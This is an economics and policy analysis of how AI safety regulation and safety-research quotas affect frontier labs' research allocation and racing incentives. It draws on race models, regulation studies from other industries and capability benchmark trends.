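This argument is strongest when the two tasks compete for the same hours and are otherwise mostly unrelated. Evaluations sometimes reveal behaviour that researchers then want to explain, so rewarding evaluation could also increase research. Many safety researchers also care about the problem itself and would keep working on it without a bonus. The multitask model describes one way compliance could crowd out research, but it can't show how much this happens at any lab.

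Holmstrom and Milgrom also used the model to explain how firms divide tasks among jobs and why they impose bureaucratic constraints. It implies that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A lab could give required evaluations to a permanent team with deadlines and targets, and keep a separate group of researchers on steady salaries with neither. It could also limit how many weeks a year a manager may borrow those researchers for a release. Both measures need more qualified people, who are hard to find when the evaluation team and the research group would recruit from the same small pool.

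### Who decides what counts as safety research

Any minimum share for safety requires someone to sort research into categories, and a lot of research belongs in more than one. For example, a system that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage is meant to improve safety, but it also improves capability, because it catches some of the agent's ordinary mistakes and so makes the agent more useful to customers.

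If labs classify their own research, a quota gives them a reason to count more of it as safety work. Anthropic's 6% excludes work that helped safety and capability equally. Suppose that work used another 10% of the company's research compute. Under a legal minimum, Anthropic could relabel it as safety work and report 16% instead of 6% without any researcher changing projects.

Independent auditors would have less reason to be generous, but they might not be able to tell the categories apart. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find the distinction very difficult, because labs know more about the work and most research mixes the two. IFP notes that a regulator may find it impossible, even in principle, to verify that a lab uses reinforcement learning only to improve alignment.

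The AI Futures Project proposes replacing the judgement with a requirement to publish. A lab would release the code and results of everything it ran on its safety compute, with a few approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. If the lab used that compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would mainly have to check that the lab had published.

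The group acknowledges that a lab will be reluctant to use its newest algorithms in experiments that it must publish, so the research may concern systems that differ from the ones that matter most. The publication requirement is also a poor test of quality, because a lab could meet its minimum by publishing a large amount of harmless, uninformative work. The group therefore wants to keep the required share low until the arrangement seems to produce real safety progress.

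A rule that sets a minimum for published research might protect open-ended research better than a rule that relies on an auditor to classify the work. Compliance tests that appear only in a confidential Model Report would not count towards that minimum. An auditor who classified work by its purpose would probably count them as safety research. A lab could then fill much of its quota with work the law already required, and cut its other safety research without breaking the rule.

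Even if all research were labeled correctly, some safety research would also advance capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research. Under its rule, a lab would officially spend 5% of its compute on capability research but advance as if it spent about 10%. In the table above, spillover of that size shortens a 15-month delay by about five months. Spillover could be larger under a quota, because a lab that must do a fixed amount of safety research has a strong incentive to choose projects that also improve its products.

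Spillover partly defeats a quota meant to slow capability research. If the aim is more safety knowledge, spillover makes the quota less burdensome, and a regulator could require more safety research. Gan tests this under 13 assumptions about how safety research works, with a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing which is true. In the ten cases without spillover, under the baseline budget, the fixed rule leaves the chance of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best rule of the same kind. With spillover, the gap reaches 5.9 points, because the regulator has required less safety research than customers could have borne.

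A regulator would therefore learn more from measuring spillover than from finer labels. In its alternative to the publication rule, the AI Futures Project would have auditors estimate how much a company could gain by using its safety findings in its best models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. The auditors would need the lab's help, and a lab that expected a high estimate to raise its minimum would have good reason to keep the estimate low.

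## Models of safety rules when labs compete

Gan's model shows how much a safety rule slows the lab that follows it, but it includes only one lab. Managers also care whether the rule slows their lab more than its rivals. Economists have studied this with models of races, in which several developers compete for a prize and share the risk of a disaster. Most of the numbers in these models are again assumptions.

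### Giving up safety to win

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which depends on its talent and money. Each also chooses once how safe to be, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

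*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the payoffs so that winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. With an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth 0.5, halfway between winning safely and a disaster.

Suppose Lab A has a capability of 1.0, Lab B has 0.8, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win with a level just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3 to B, while losing would be worth 0.25 (half of A's 0.5), so B would cut its safety and win. If A chooses 0.4, B can win only by going below 0.2, and losing is already worth 0.2. B has no reason to go lower, so A wins with a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. In general:

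winner's safety = capability lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. According to the EA Forum's page on AI races, teams take more risk when they know their own capability, or everyone's, than when they know neither. A lab that sees a rival close behind knows how much safety it would have to give up to stay ahead.

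These results assume that each team chooses only once, and so cannot respond to its rivals, and that safety always slows development. The first assumption is the less realistic one, because frontier labs release models repeatedly and watch each other closely.

Later models disagree about how the number of labs affects risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that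 a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier reached nearly the opposite result about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players engage in an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Having two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a rule whose costs drive small labs out of the race would make the remaining labs more careful.

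### The safety tax and the price of compute

The safety tax is the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how it interacts with the price of compute. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a lab with 60 units against a rival's 40 wins 60% of the time. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are:

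safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

Here A is the productivity of safety work, and α is how well that work scales with compute. The safety tax is θ, and the higher it is, the more safety work a lab needs to offset each gain in performance.

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β, where β is how well performance scales with compute. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, the threshold is 1. In that case, if θ is 2, a lab that doubles its compute for both uses lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by about 29%, because the added risk from higher performance outweighs the gain in safety. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by about 19%.

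Requiring automated monitoring of every training run would work somewhat like an increase in the price of compute, since the cost of monitoring would grow with the compute a lab used. A paperwork requirement wouldn't have this effect, because a larger training run doesn't need a proportionally longer report.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend its cheap compute on safety. But a small subsidy can make the outcome less safe if the safety tax is substantial. Proposals such as IFP's, which would subsidise compute for labs' alignment teams, could have this effect, because a lab could move the chips it saved to capability research. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them.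 The result about large subsidies also assumes a prize of fixed size, so a lab already sure of winning gains nothing from further performance.

### When labs can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of institutions, rises at a constant rate. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can happen that ends both firms' profits.

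The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as an "effective hazard" and compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

In these formulas, g is the speed at which safety advances as a share of firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits (not the α in the safety-tax formula), and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing. Between the cutoffs, pacing (keeping capability level with safety) and always racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not.

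The middle range is the most interesting for policy because both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, if the leader slows until its rival catches up and the rival races throughout, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. This 1.5% loss is enough to keep it racing. The leader would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up. In this range, a common rule would mainly need to assure each firm that the other will slow down too.

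Secrecy makes this assurance harder to give. If a firm can hide its internal models for a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the firm can build a lead of half a year's full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR reveal their internal progress.

The two models seem to conflict because labs use information about rivals differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this information is dangerous because a lab chooses only once and can use it to decide how much safety to give up. Labs that meet repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating and respond. Frontier labs are closer to the repeated case, but the rules don't fully give them the information they would need, since Model Reports under the EU Code go to the AI Office and not to competitors.

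*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, the fear of coming second makes players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of catastrophe can deter firms from racing because the danger depends on how far the leader goes and each firm can respond to the other's restraint.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the single-lab model. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, while safety's share stays at 5%. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

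Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) for a lab to accept it. A lab in the race requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 comes from impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the labs chose one research share together to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. They would then take 69 months instead of 18 to get through the period, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

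Gan sets the strength of the contest by assumption, so that racing labs put half their compute into capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the required reduction falls from 8.3 to 1.7 points, so the incentive to race depends heavily on that chance, which nobody knows.

### Two labs under different rules

A safety rule can change two labs' relative positions before either responds strategically. Suppose Lab A has 100 capability researchers and Lab B has 80, all equally productive, and the next model takes 1,000 researcher-months of work. The rule moves some of these researchers to compliance work, and neither lab can hire replacements. The last column uses Jensen and colleagues' formula for the chance of winning, with performance proportional to the number of remaining capability researchers.

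| Rule | Researchers left (A, B) | A finishes | B finishes | A's lead | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100, 80 | 10.0 months | 12.5 months | 2.5 months | 55.6% |
| 10% of researchers at both labs | 90, 72 | 11.1 months | 13.9 months | 2.8 months | 55.6% |
| 10% at A only | 90, 80 | 11.1 months | 12.5 months | 1.4 months | 52.9% |
| 25% at A only | 75, 80 | 13.3 months | 12.5 months | −0.8 months | 48.4% |
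| Ten researchers at each lab | 90, 70 | 11.1 months | 14.3 months | 3.2 months | 56.3% |

A rule that takes the same share from both labs, or makes both wait an extra month before release, cannot change their order. The extra month leaves A exactly 2.5 months ahead. In Gan's version of the contest, each lab's odds depend only on the difference between arrival dates, so an equal delay doesn't change them.

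A rule that binds only the leader, A, puts B ahead once it takes more than 20% of A's researchers. The Future Society's estimate is a far smaller share of a large lab's staff, so the direct labour of testing is unlikely to erase a lead of this size. Delay is a greater threat to the lead, because if A had to wait three months for outside evaluations that B could skip, B would release first even if A lost no researchers.

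The fixed staffing requirement takes 10% of A's researchers and 12.5% of B's, so it widens the larger lab's lead. Although the rule is the same for both labs, it can also put the larger lab ahead of a smaller, more productive one that would otherwise finish first. Suppose B's researchers are 30% more productive, so that B finishes in 9.6 months without the requirement. A requirement of ten people leaves B narrowly in front, but a requirement of 15 puts A ahead.

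A common rule can also reverse the order when one lab was already more careful. Suppose A had assigned 25 of its 100 researchers to safety testing and B had assigned none of its 80. B would have 80 people on capability research against A's 75 and would finish first. If a law then required both labs to use a quarter of their researchers for testing, A would change nothing and B would fall to 60. A would regain the lead because its caution would no longer put it at a disadvantage. A rule could also put B ahead if neither lab had been testing before. If it required 25% of A's researchers but only 5% of B's, perhaps because B's systems were easier to test, B would have 76 people on capability research against A's 75.

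### Binding one lab or all of them

The usual argument against unilateral rules is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. On this view, a rule that binds only one side gives the other the lead and does little to reduce the shared danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning and rejects it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). If he is right, countries will not agree on common rules, and any national rule is partly unilateral.

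Armstrong and colleagues' model can test the argument, with the same capabilities as before (1.0 for A, 0.8 for B) and an enmity of 0.5. Suppose a law sets a minimum safety level, either for A alone or for both labs. The model's equations give these results.

| Minimum safety level | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5, for A only | B | 0.3 | 70% |
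| 0.5, for both | A | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8, for A only | B | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8, for both | A | 1.0 | 0% |

The one-sided rule gives B the lead whether it is mild or strict. The mild version also increases the danger, because B wins with less safety than A would have chosen without any law. The strict version reduces the danger even though A loses, because B doesn't have to cut its safety as far to win. Under a common minimum, A keeps the lead and is safer than the law requires. B can't go below the minimum, so A can use its whole capability lead for extra safety and still win. The zero in the last row follows from the chosen numbers and is not a realistic forecast.

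B's response is the weakest part of the case against unilateral rules, because in other models rivals also have a reason to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, according to UChicago Harris, that if one firm can convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A law could make that commitment more credible than a company policy could, because a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

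In Gan's calibration, restraint by one lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level they would choose jointly, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. In this model, when there are three or more similar labs, rivals respond to a small cut by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps without winning it.

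Labs may therefore have a selfish reason to ask for common rules, which reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about AI companies' calls for regulation, and it would fit OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53. But a large lab could also favour common rules because the fixed costs of compliance weigh more on smaller rivals. Either motive would lead it to support the same law, so its support is poor evidence of which motive it has.

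Another way to reduce the pressure is to make losing less bad. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose A and B both pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits. That lowers the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises A's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 without any required minimum. The pledge has to be credible, though, and a firm that has just won such a prize may be powerful enough to avoid paying.

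For labs that sell in the same markets, the EU and state laws are closer to common rules than to unilateral ones, but they regulate safety work and leave speed to each lab. Gan models a similar rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If the labs also set their capability research share jointly, the chance falls to 4%. The model exaggerates the labs' response because it leaves customers' payments out of their decisions, so safety and capability research take up all the compute and none is left to serve customers. A real lab that needs revenue would have to take at least some of the extra safety compute from capability research.

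## Studies of regulation and research in other industries

Economists have measured how research at firms changed after a new rule or a shift in prices, in industries from oil refining to mobile apps. None of these studies covers frontier labs, but they show whether new research priorities displaced other research in those industries, and roughly by how much.

### Pollution rules and the Porter hypothesis

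In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, suggested that environmental regulation could help a country's firms compete by prompting them to innovate. *Environmental Regulation And Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) distinguished three versions of this "Porter hypothesis". In the narrow version, rules prompt innovation only if they set an outcome and let firms choose how to reach it. In the weak version, rules lead firms to research cheaper ways to comply, but still leave them worse off overall. In the strong version, firms normally overlook some profitable ideas, and the shock of a new rule makes them find enough of these to more than cover the cost of complying.

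Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 fits the narrow version well. The Code prescribes much of the method, while SB 53 lets labs choose the method but sets no required level of safety. The strong version is possible at a lab, since Anthropic's repairs to its training environments in spring 2026 helped both safety and capability. No law required those repairs, however.

Jaffe and Palmer compared 24 groups of US manufacturing industries between 1975 and 1991, using a Census Bureau survey of spending on pollution control. They asked whether an industry's research spending rose after its own compliance spending rose:

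log(research) = β × log(compliance spending the year before) + effects of output, government research, industry and year

The estimated β was about 0.15, so a 10% rise in compliance spending went with a rise of about 1.5% in research spending a year later. Without the adjustment for industry, the sign reverses, because high-tech industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control. Comparing a regulated AI lab with an ordinary software company could lead to the same kind of mistake.

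Individual industries also differed widely from the average. Eight of the 24 showed a clear increase in research under every measure of compliance spending that Jaffe and Palmer used, and fabricated metals showed a clear decrease. They found no detectable effect on patents. The extra research may have produced few inventions, but the patent data are rough because the Patent Office sorts patents by technology, not by the industry that produced them.

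The data contain only total research spending, which is their main limitation for studying diversion. Jaffe and Palmer acknowledged that the increase could be "merely an expensive diversion" from firms' other research. For example, an industry might spend $100 million on research, including $5 million on pollution. If, after a new rule, the total rose to $101.5 million and pollution research rose to $11.5 million, total research would be up 1.5%, but all other research would have fallen from $95 million to $90 million.

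Kneller and Manderson (2010) separated environmental research from other research in data on UK manufacturing from 2000 to 2006. Greater pressure to reduce pollution increased environmental research but did not increase total research. They concluded that the environmental work may have crowded out other, possibly more productive, projects.

### Displacement inside the same firm

The most direct evidence that a rule shifted research within firms comes from Austria. Roediger-Schluga surveyed firms after Austria introduced new limits on volatile organic compounds, which evaporate from products such as paints. *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, 2009) reports that most of the affected firms had cancelled or postponed other research projects to do more environmental research. The survey may overstate the effect, because regulated firms have a reason to blame regulation for their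 lost projects.

Popp and Newell's own study uses patents instead of firms' accounts of themselves. They wanted to know whether a company that did more energy research did less of everything else. Firms don't publish research spending in that much detail, so Popp and Newell counted patent applications from 1970 to 1999. One sample had 31 firms working on alternative energy, including Exxon and Westinghouse, and the other had 13 firms working on more efficient vehicles. For each firm and year, they estimated:

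other patents = a × last year's other patents + b × energy patents + effects of firm size, firm and year

If b is zero, energy research displaces nothing. If b is −1, each new energy patent replaces one patent of another kind.

A firm may produce more patents of every kind in a good year, which would hide any displacement. Popp and Newell therefore used instruments, variables that predict energy patents but should not affect other patents directly, such as the firm's energy patents two years earlier. Their instruments predicted the previous year's other patents poorly, so they also tried adding another instrument, and then dropped those patents from the equation. The table gives their estimates of b, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from their t-statistics.

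| Version | Alternative-energy firms | Vehicle firms |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | −1.65 (−3.2 to −0.1) | −0.51 (−6.4 to 5.3) |
| One more instrument | −1.62 (−3.2 to −0.1) | −1.28 (−5.7 to 3.2) |
| Without last year's patents | −1.44 (−3.5 to 0.6) | 1.61 (−3.9 to 7.1) |

The alternative-energy estimates suggest full displacement. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, which is very uncertain and may be overstated. Taken literally, the second version implies that one more energy patent every year would eventually reduce a firm's other patents by between five and six a year, which is hard to explain by moving a fixed research budget around.

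Popp and Newell found no evidence of crowding out at the vehicle firms. The result is weak because the interval includes both severe displacement and a large gain in other research.

They then looked at which research 12 oil refiners had cut back. As alternative-energy research boomed and then declined between 1973 and 1987, its share of the refiners' patents was negatively correlated with the shares for refining (−0.60) and drilling wells (−0.65), but only weakly with the share for pollution control (−0.14). Some negative correlation is inevitable because the shares must add up to 100%, but the difference between these correlations is large. Alternative-energy research seems to have displaced fossil-fuel research much more than it displaced other environmental research.

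Popp and Newell think firms shifted research from traditional fuels to alternative energy because alternative energy became more profitable and traditional fuels less so. Shared skills could also explain the shift. Two thirds of the refiners' alternative-energy patents concerned fuels made from coal, which probably needed many of the same chemists as oil refining. If displacement follows skills, required evaluations at a frontier lab would take people from safety research at least as much as from capability research. The finding would then be less encouraging for AI safety than it sounds, even though it resembles a shift from capability research to safety.

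In a 2009 draft, Popp and Newell thought a shortage of money might be partly responsible for the displacement, because firms patented more after their sales rose. In the published version, Popp and Newell (2012) attributed it to managers choosing more profitable research, not to limits on total spending. A subsidy could restore the lost projects if money was short, but it might not if managers no longer wanted those projects as much. A safety law also changes which work is profitable, since a lab that cannot finish its evaluations cannot release its model.

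Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on the value of the lost research. Later patents cited the refiners' alternative-energy patents about 7% more often than their refining patents, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which innovations a size threshold discourages

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and follow several other labour rules. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study whether regulation discourages research. The data cover 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the sample.

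Larger firms are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dips just below 50 employees. Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products grew. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, apparently because growth would have taken them over the 50-employee threshold.

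Getting from this to an effect on the whole economy requires a model. Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as a tax on profits, t, for firms above the threshold. Innovation rises with size more slowly there than among smaller firms, and the difference reveals the tax:

slope above the threshold ÷ slope below it = (1 − t)^(1/(η − 1))

Here η measures how steeply the cost of innovation rises as a firm does more of it. The ratio of the slopes is 0.949. With η set at 1.5, the exponent is 2, so the tax t is about 2.6%. In the model, this tax lowers total innovation by 5.7% and annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

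The 5.7% loss is much less certain than the drop below the threshold. The two slopes differ by 0.092 in the units Aghion and colleagues use, with a standard error of about 0.11 if the slopes are independent, as they assume in their simulations. In those simulations, the loss is 1.0% at the 25th percentile and 10.5% at the 75th. Raising η alone from 1.3 to 2 lowers the estimated loss from 9.2% to 2.9%. For exporting manufacturers, which innovate more, the estimated loss is about 15%.

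The rules mainly discouraged minor innovations. The weaker response to demand near the threshold appeared among the 90% of patents with the fewest later citations, but not among the top 10%. Aghion and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured novelty from the text of the patents. They argue that a firm incurs the cost of crossing the threshold however far past it the firm grows, so a small improvement may not be worthwhile while a big one still is. They acknowledge that Griffith and Macartney found the opposite when comparing multinationals' subsidiaries in different countries, where stronger job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect incremental innovation.

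AI laws have thresholds too, and a developer with revenue just under California's $500 million limit might hesitate in the same way, but the largest labs are well past it. In the French model, firms above the threshold also innovate less, because the tax takes a constant share of their profits. Compliance costs at frontier labs probably don't grow in proportion to profits, since The Future Society's estimates of those costs rise far more slowly than investment in the AI model.

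The result about minor innovations may reverse under the EU Code. The French threshold favours large innovations, but the Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models gives a lab some reason to prefer small steps.

### Apps after the EU's data protection regulation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, required app developers to ask users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct and erase that data. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the regulation caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

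They also modeled how developers decide to enter the market and how users choose apps, and used the model to estimate that the GDPR reduced both app use and consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run. The surviving apps became less intrusive, though, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR, since it lacks a key variable and has no control group of apps the GDPR did not affect. The objection is serious because, without a control group, the effects of any other change in the Play Store around May 2018 could be mistaken for effects of the law. The fall in new apps is a separate measurement, but the lack of a control group also makes it hard to attribute that fall to the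 GDPR with confidence.

Even a correct estimate would be of limited use for frontier labs. Janßen and colleagues counted products in a market with a huge number of developers, many of whom could leave without losing much. A lab that has spent billions of dollars on models is unlikely to give them up over a reporting duty. The study also cannot show whether the developers who stayed moved engineers from new features to privacy work, which would be closer to a lab reallocating its research effort.

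### How compliance costs vary with company size

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much US firms spend complying with government rules of every kind. It combines data on the jobs at individual workplaces with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, works out how much of each occupation's time goes to compliance, and adds up the wages paid for that time. Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the paper's narrow measure and 3.33% by a broad one that includes corporate tax.

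Medium-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. At firms with around 500 employees, the share is 47% higher than at small firms and 18% higher than at large ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. Small firms are exempt from many rules, while large ones can spread fixed costs over more staff. Differences in enforcement may also contribute.

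At a company the size of Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, 1.34% would equal 71 people and 3.33% would equal 176, if compliance staff earned average pay. The Future Society's assumptions imply that complying with AI laws would take about six person-years for five model releases. Ten times that, the stress test used earlier, would be about 60, slightly less than the 71 that represents an average firm's narrow burden from all regulation.

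The measure omits compliance work that firms buy from outside lawyers and accountants. This matters little, since Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. The method's reliance on the usual tasks of each occupation is a greater problem for studying labs. If an interpretability researcher spent a month on a Model Report, the measure would count very little of that time, because compliance is not a normal part of a research scientist's job.

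### What carries over to frontier labs

Of the problems studied in other industries, the shortage of specialists applies most closely to frontier AI labs. Jaffe and Palmer noted that the supply of research resources hardly changes in the short run, so more research in regulated industries may mean less elsewhere. Qualified evaluators are also in short supply, and a study of one frontier lab would miss any loss at the rivals or universities it hired them from.

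The largest labs can easily pay for a compliance department and can raise far more money than most of the firms in Popp and Newell's sample, but their size doesn't solve the shortage of evaluators. Mandated safety duties may therefore burden their few evaluators as heavily as they would burden a small company.

Very fast growth makes displacement harder to see. The industries and firms in these studies changed their research gradually, so a large new programme usually meant cutting something. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, by contrast, nearly quadrupled in a year. If a lab's safety staff grows from 100 to 200 in a year and a new law moves 40 of them to compliance work, the number doing open-ended research still rises from 100 to 160. A comparison of the two years would show no crowding out, even though 200 people would have been doing open-ended research without the law,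 assuming the lab had hired the same number anyway.

There are also too few labs for most of these methods. Aghion and colleagues had data on more than 180,000 firms, and Popp and Newell could not get a useful estimate for vehicle makers from 254 yearly observations. Six labs observed for two years would provide 12 yearly observations. Comparing groups within a lab would work better. Each major release requires a burst of evaluation, so a researcher with access to staff records could check whether specialists who qualify as evaluators drop more of their own projects around a release than colleagues who don't qualify. Several releases at several labs would provide many more comparisons than annual company totals, although the colleagues would be a poor control group if the release disrupted their work too.

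Automation further weakens the comparison with AI labs. When an oil company moved a chemist from refining to synthetic fuels in 1975, it lost her work on refining, but a lab can use AI agents to do part of a reassigned researcher's work. French firms near the 50-employee threshold did something similar on a small scale when demand grew, filing more patents for labour-saving technology and fewer of other kinds. Labs can automate much more, but some of the displacement would then fall on compute and supervision rather than researchers' time.

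## The pace of regulated labs against their rivals

If required safety work were slowing the leading labs a lot, their models would probably be improving more slowly than before the laws, or developers under lighter rules would be catching up. Data up to November 2026 show neither. But over the same period, budgets grew much larger and AI began doing part of the research, and both changes could hide a slowdown caused by the rules.

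### The frontier before and after the laws

Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI data, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and refits the other scores as it adds models and tests. Those scores can therefore shift by a few points between editions. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 below comes from the edition Globaia charted in November 2026, and the others come from Epoch AI's December 2025 table.

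| Period | Best model at the start | Best model at the end | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the EU duties | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 (132.3) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 17.7 | About 15 |
| EU duties only | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (154.0) | 4.0 | About 14 |
| Mostly EU duties and SB 53 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (154.0) | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 (174) | 20 | About 20 |

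The middle row is nearly useless because it covers just over three months and the 95% range for Gemini 3 Pro's score is so wide that the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 30 points a year. The last row is more informative but depends on a jump in November 2026, which Globaia says could be a one-off. The first row is sensitive to its starting point. If it began 11 days earlier, with GPT-4o, the rate before the EU duties would be almost 18 points a year. Progress probably did not slow after the laws and may have sped up.

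A comparison starting in 2023 would show a much bigger acceleration, but the laws did not cause it. Epoch AI found that the best score started growing 90% faster in April 2024, more than a year before the EU duties began. It later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The index also misses a lot of what customers pay for. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. A lab could fall behind its rivals in practical usefulness without its score showing it.

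### The lead over open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed models on average. In May 2026, it estimated the lag at four months. It reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A heavy regulatory burden on closed labs would shrink the open-weight lag, but the lag grew, although a one-month change could come from differences in measurement.

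On Epoch's scores, the best Chinese model was 4.7 points behind GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By the end of December, the best Chinese score had barely risen and was 8.7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro's. The US lead nearly doubled in the first five months of the EU duties, although the uncertainty ranges of the two December models overlap.

The open-versus-closed and China-versus-US comparisons largely cover the same companies. The top open-weight models in the December table are all Chinese, and the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is more than five points behind them.

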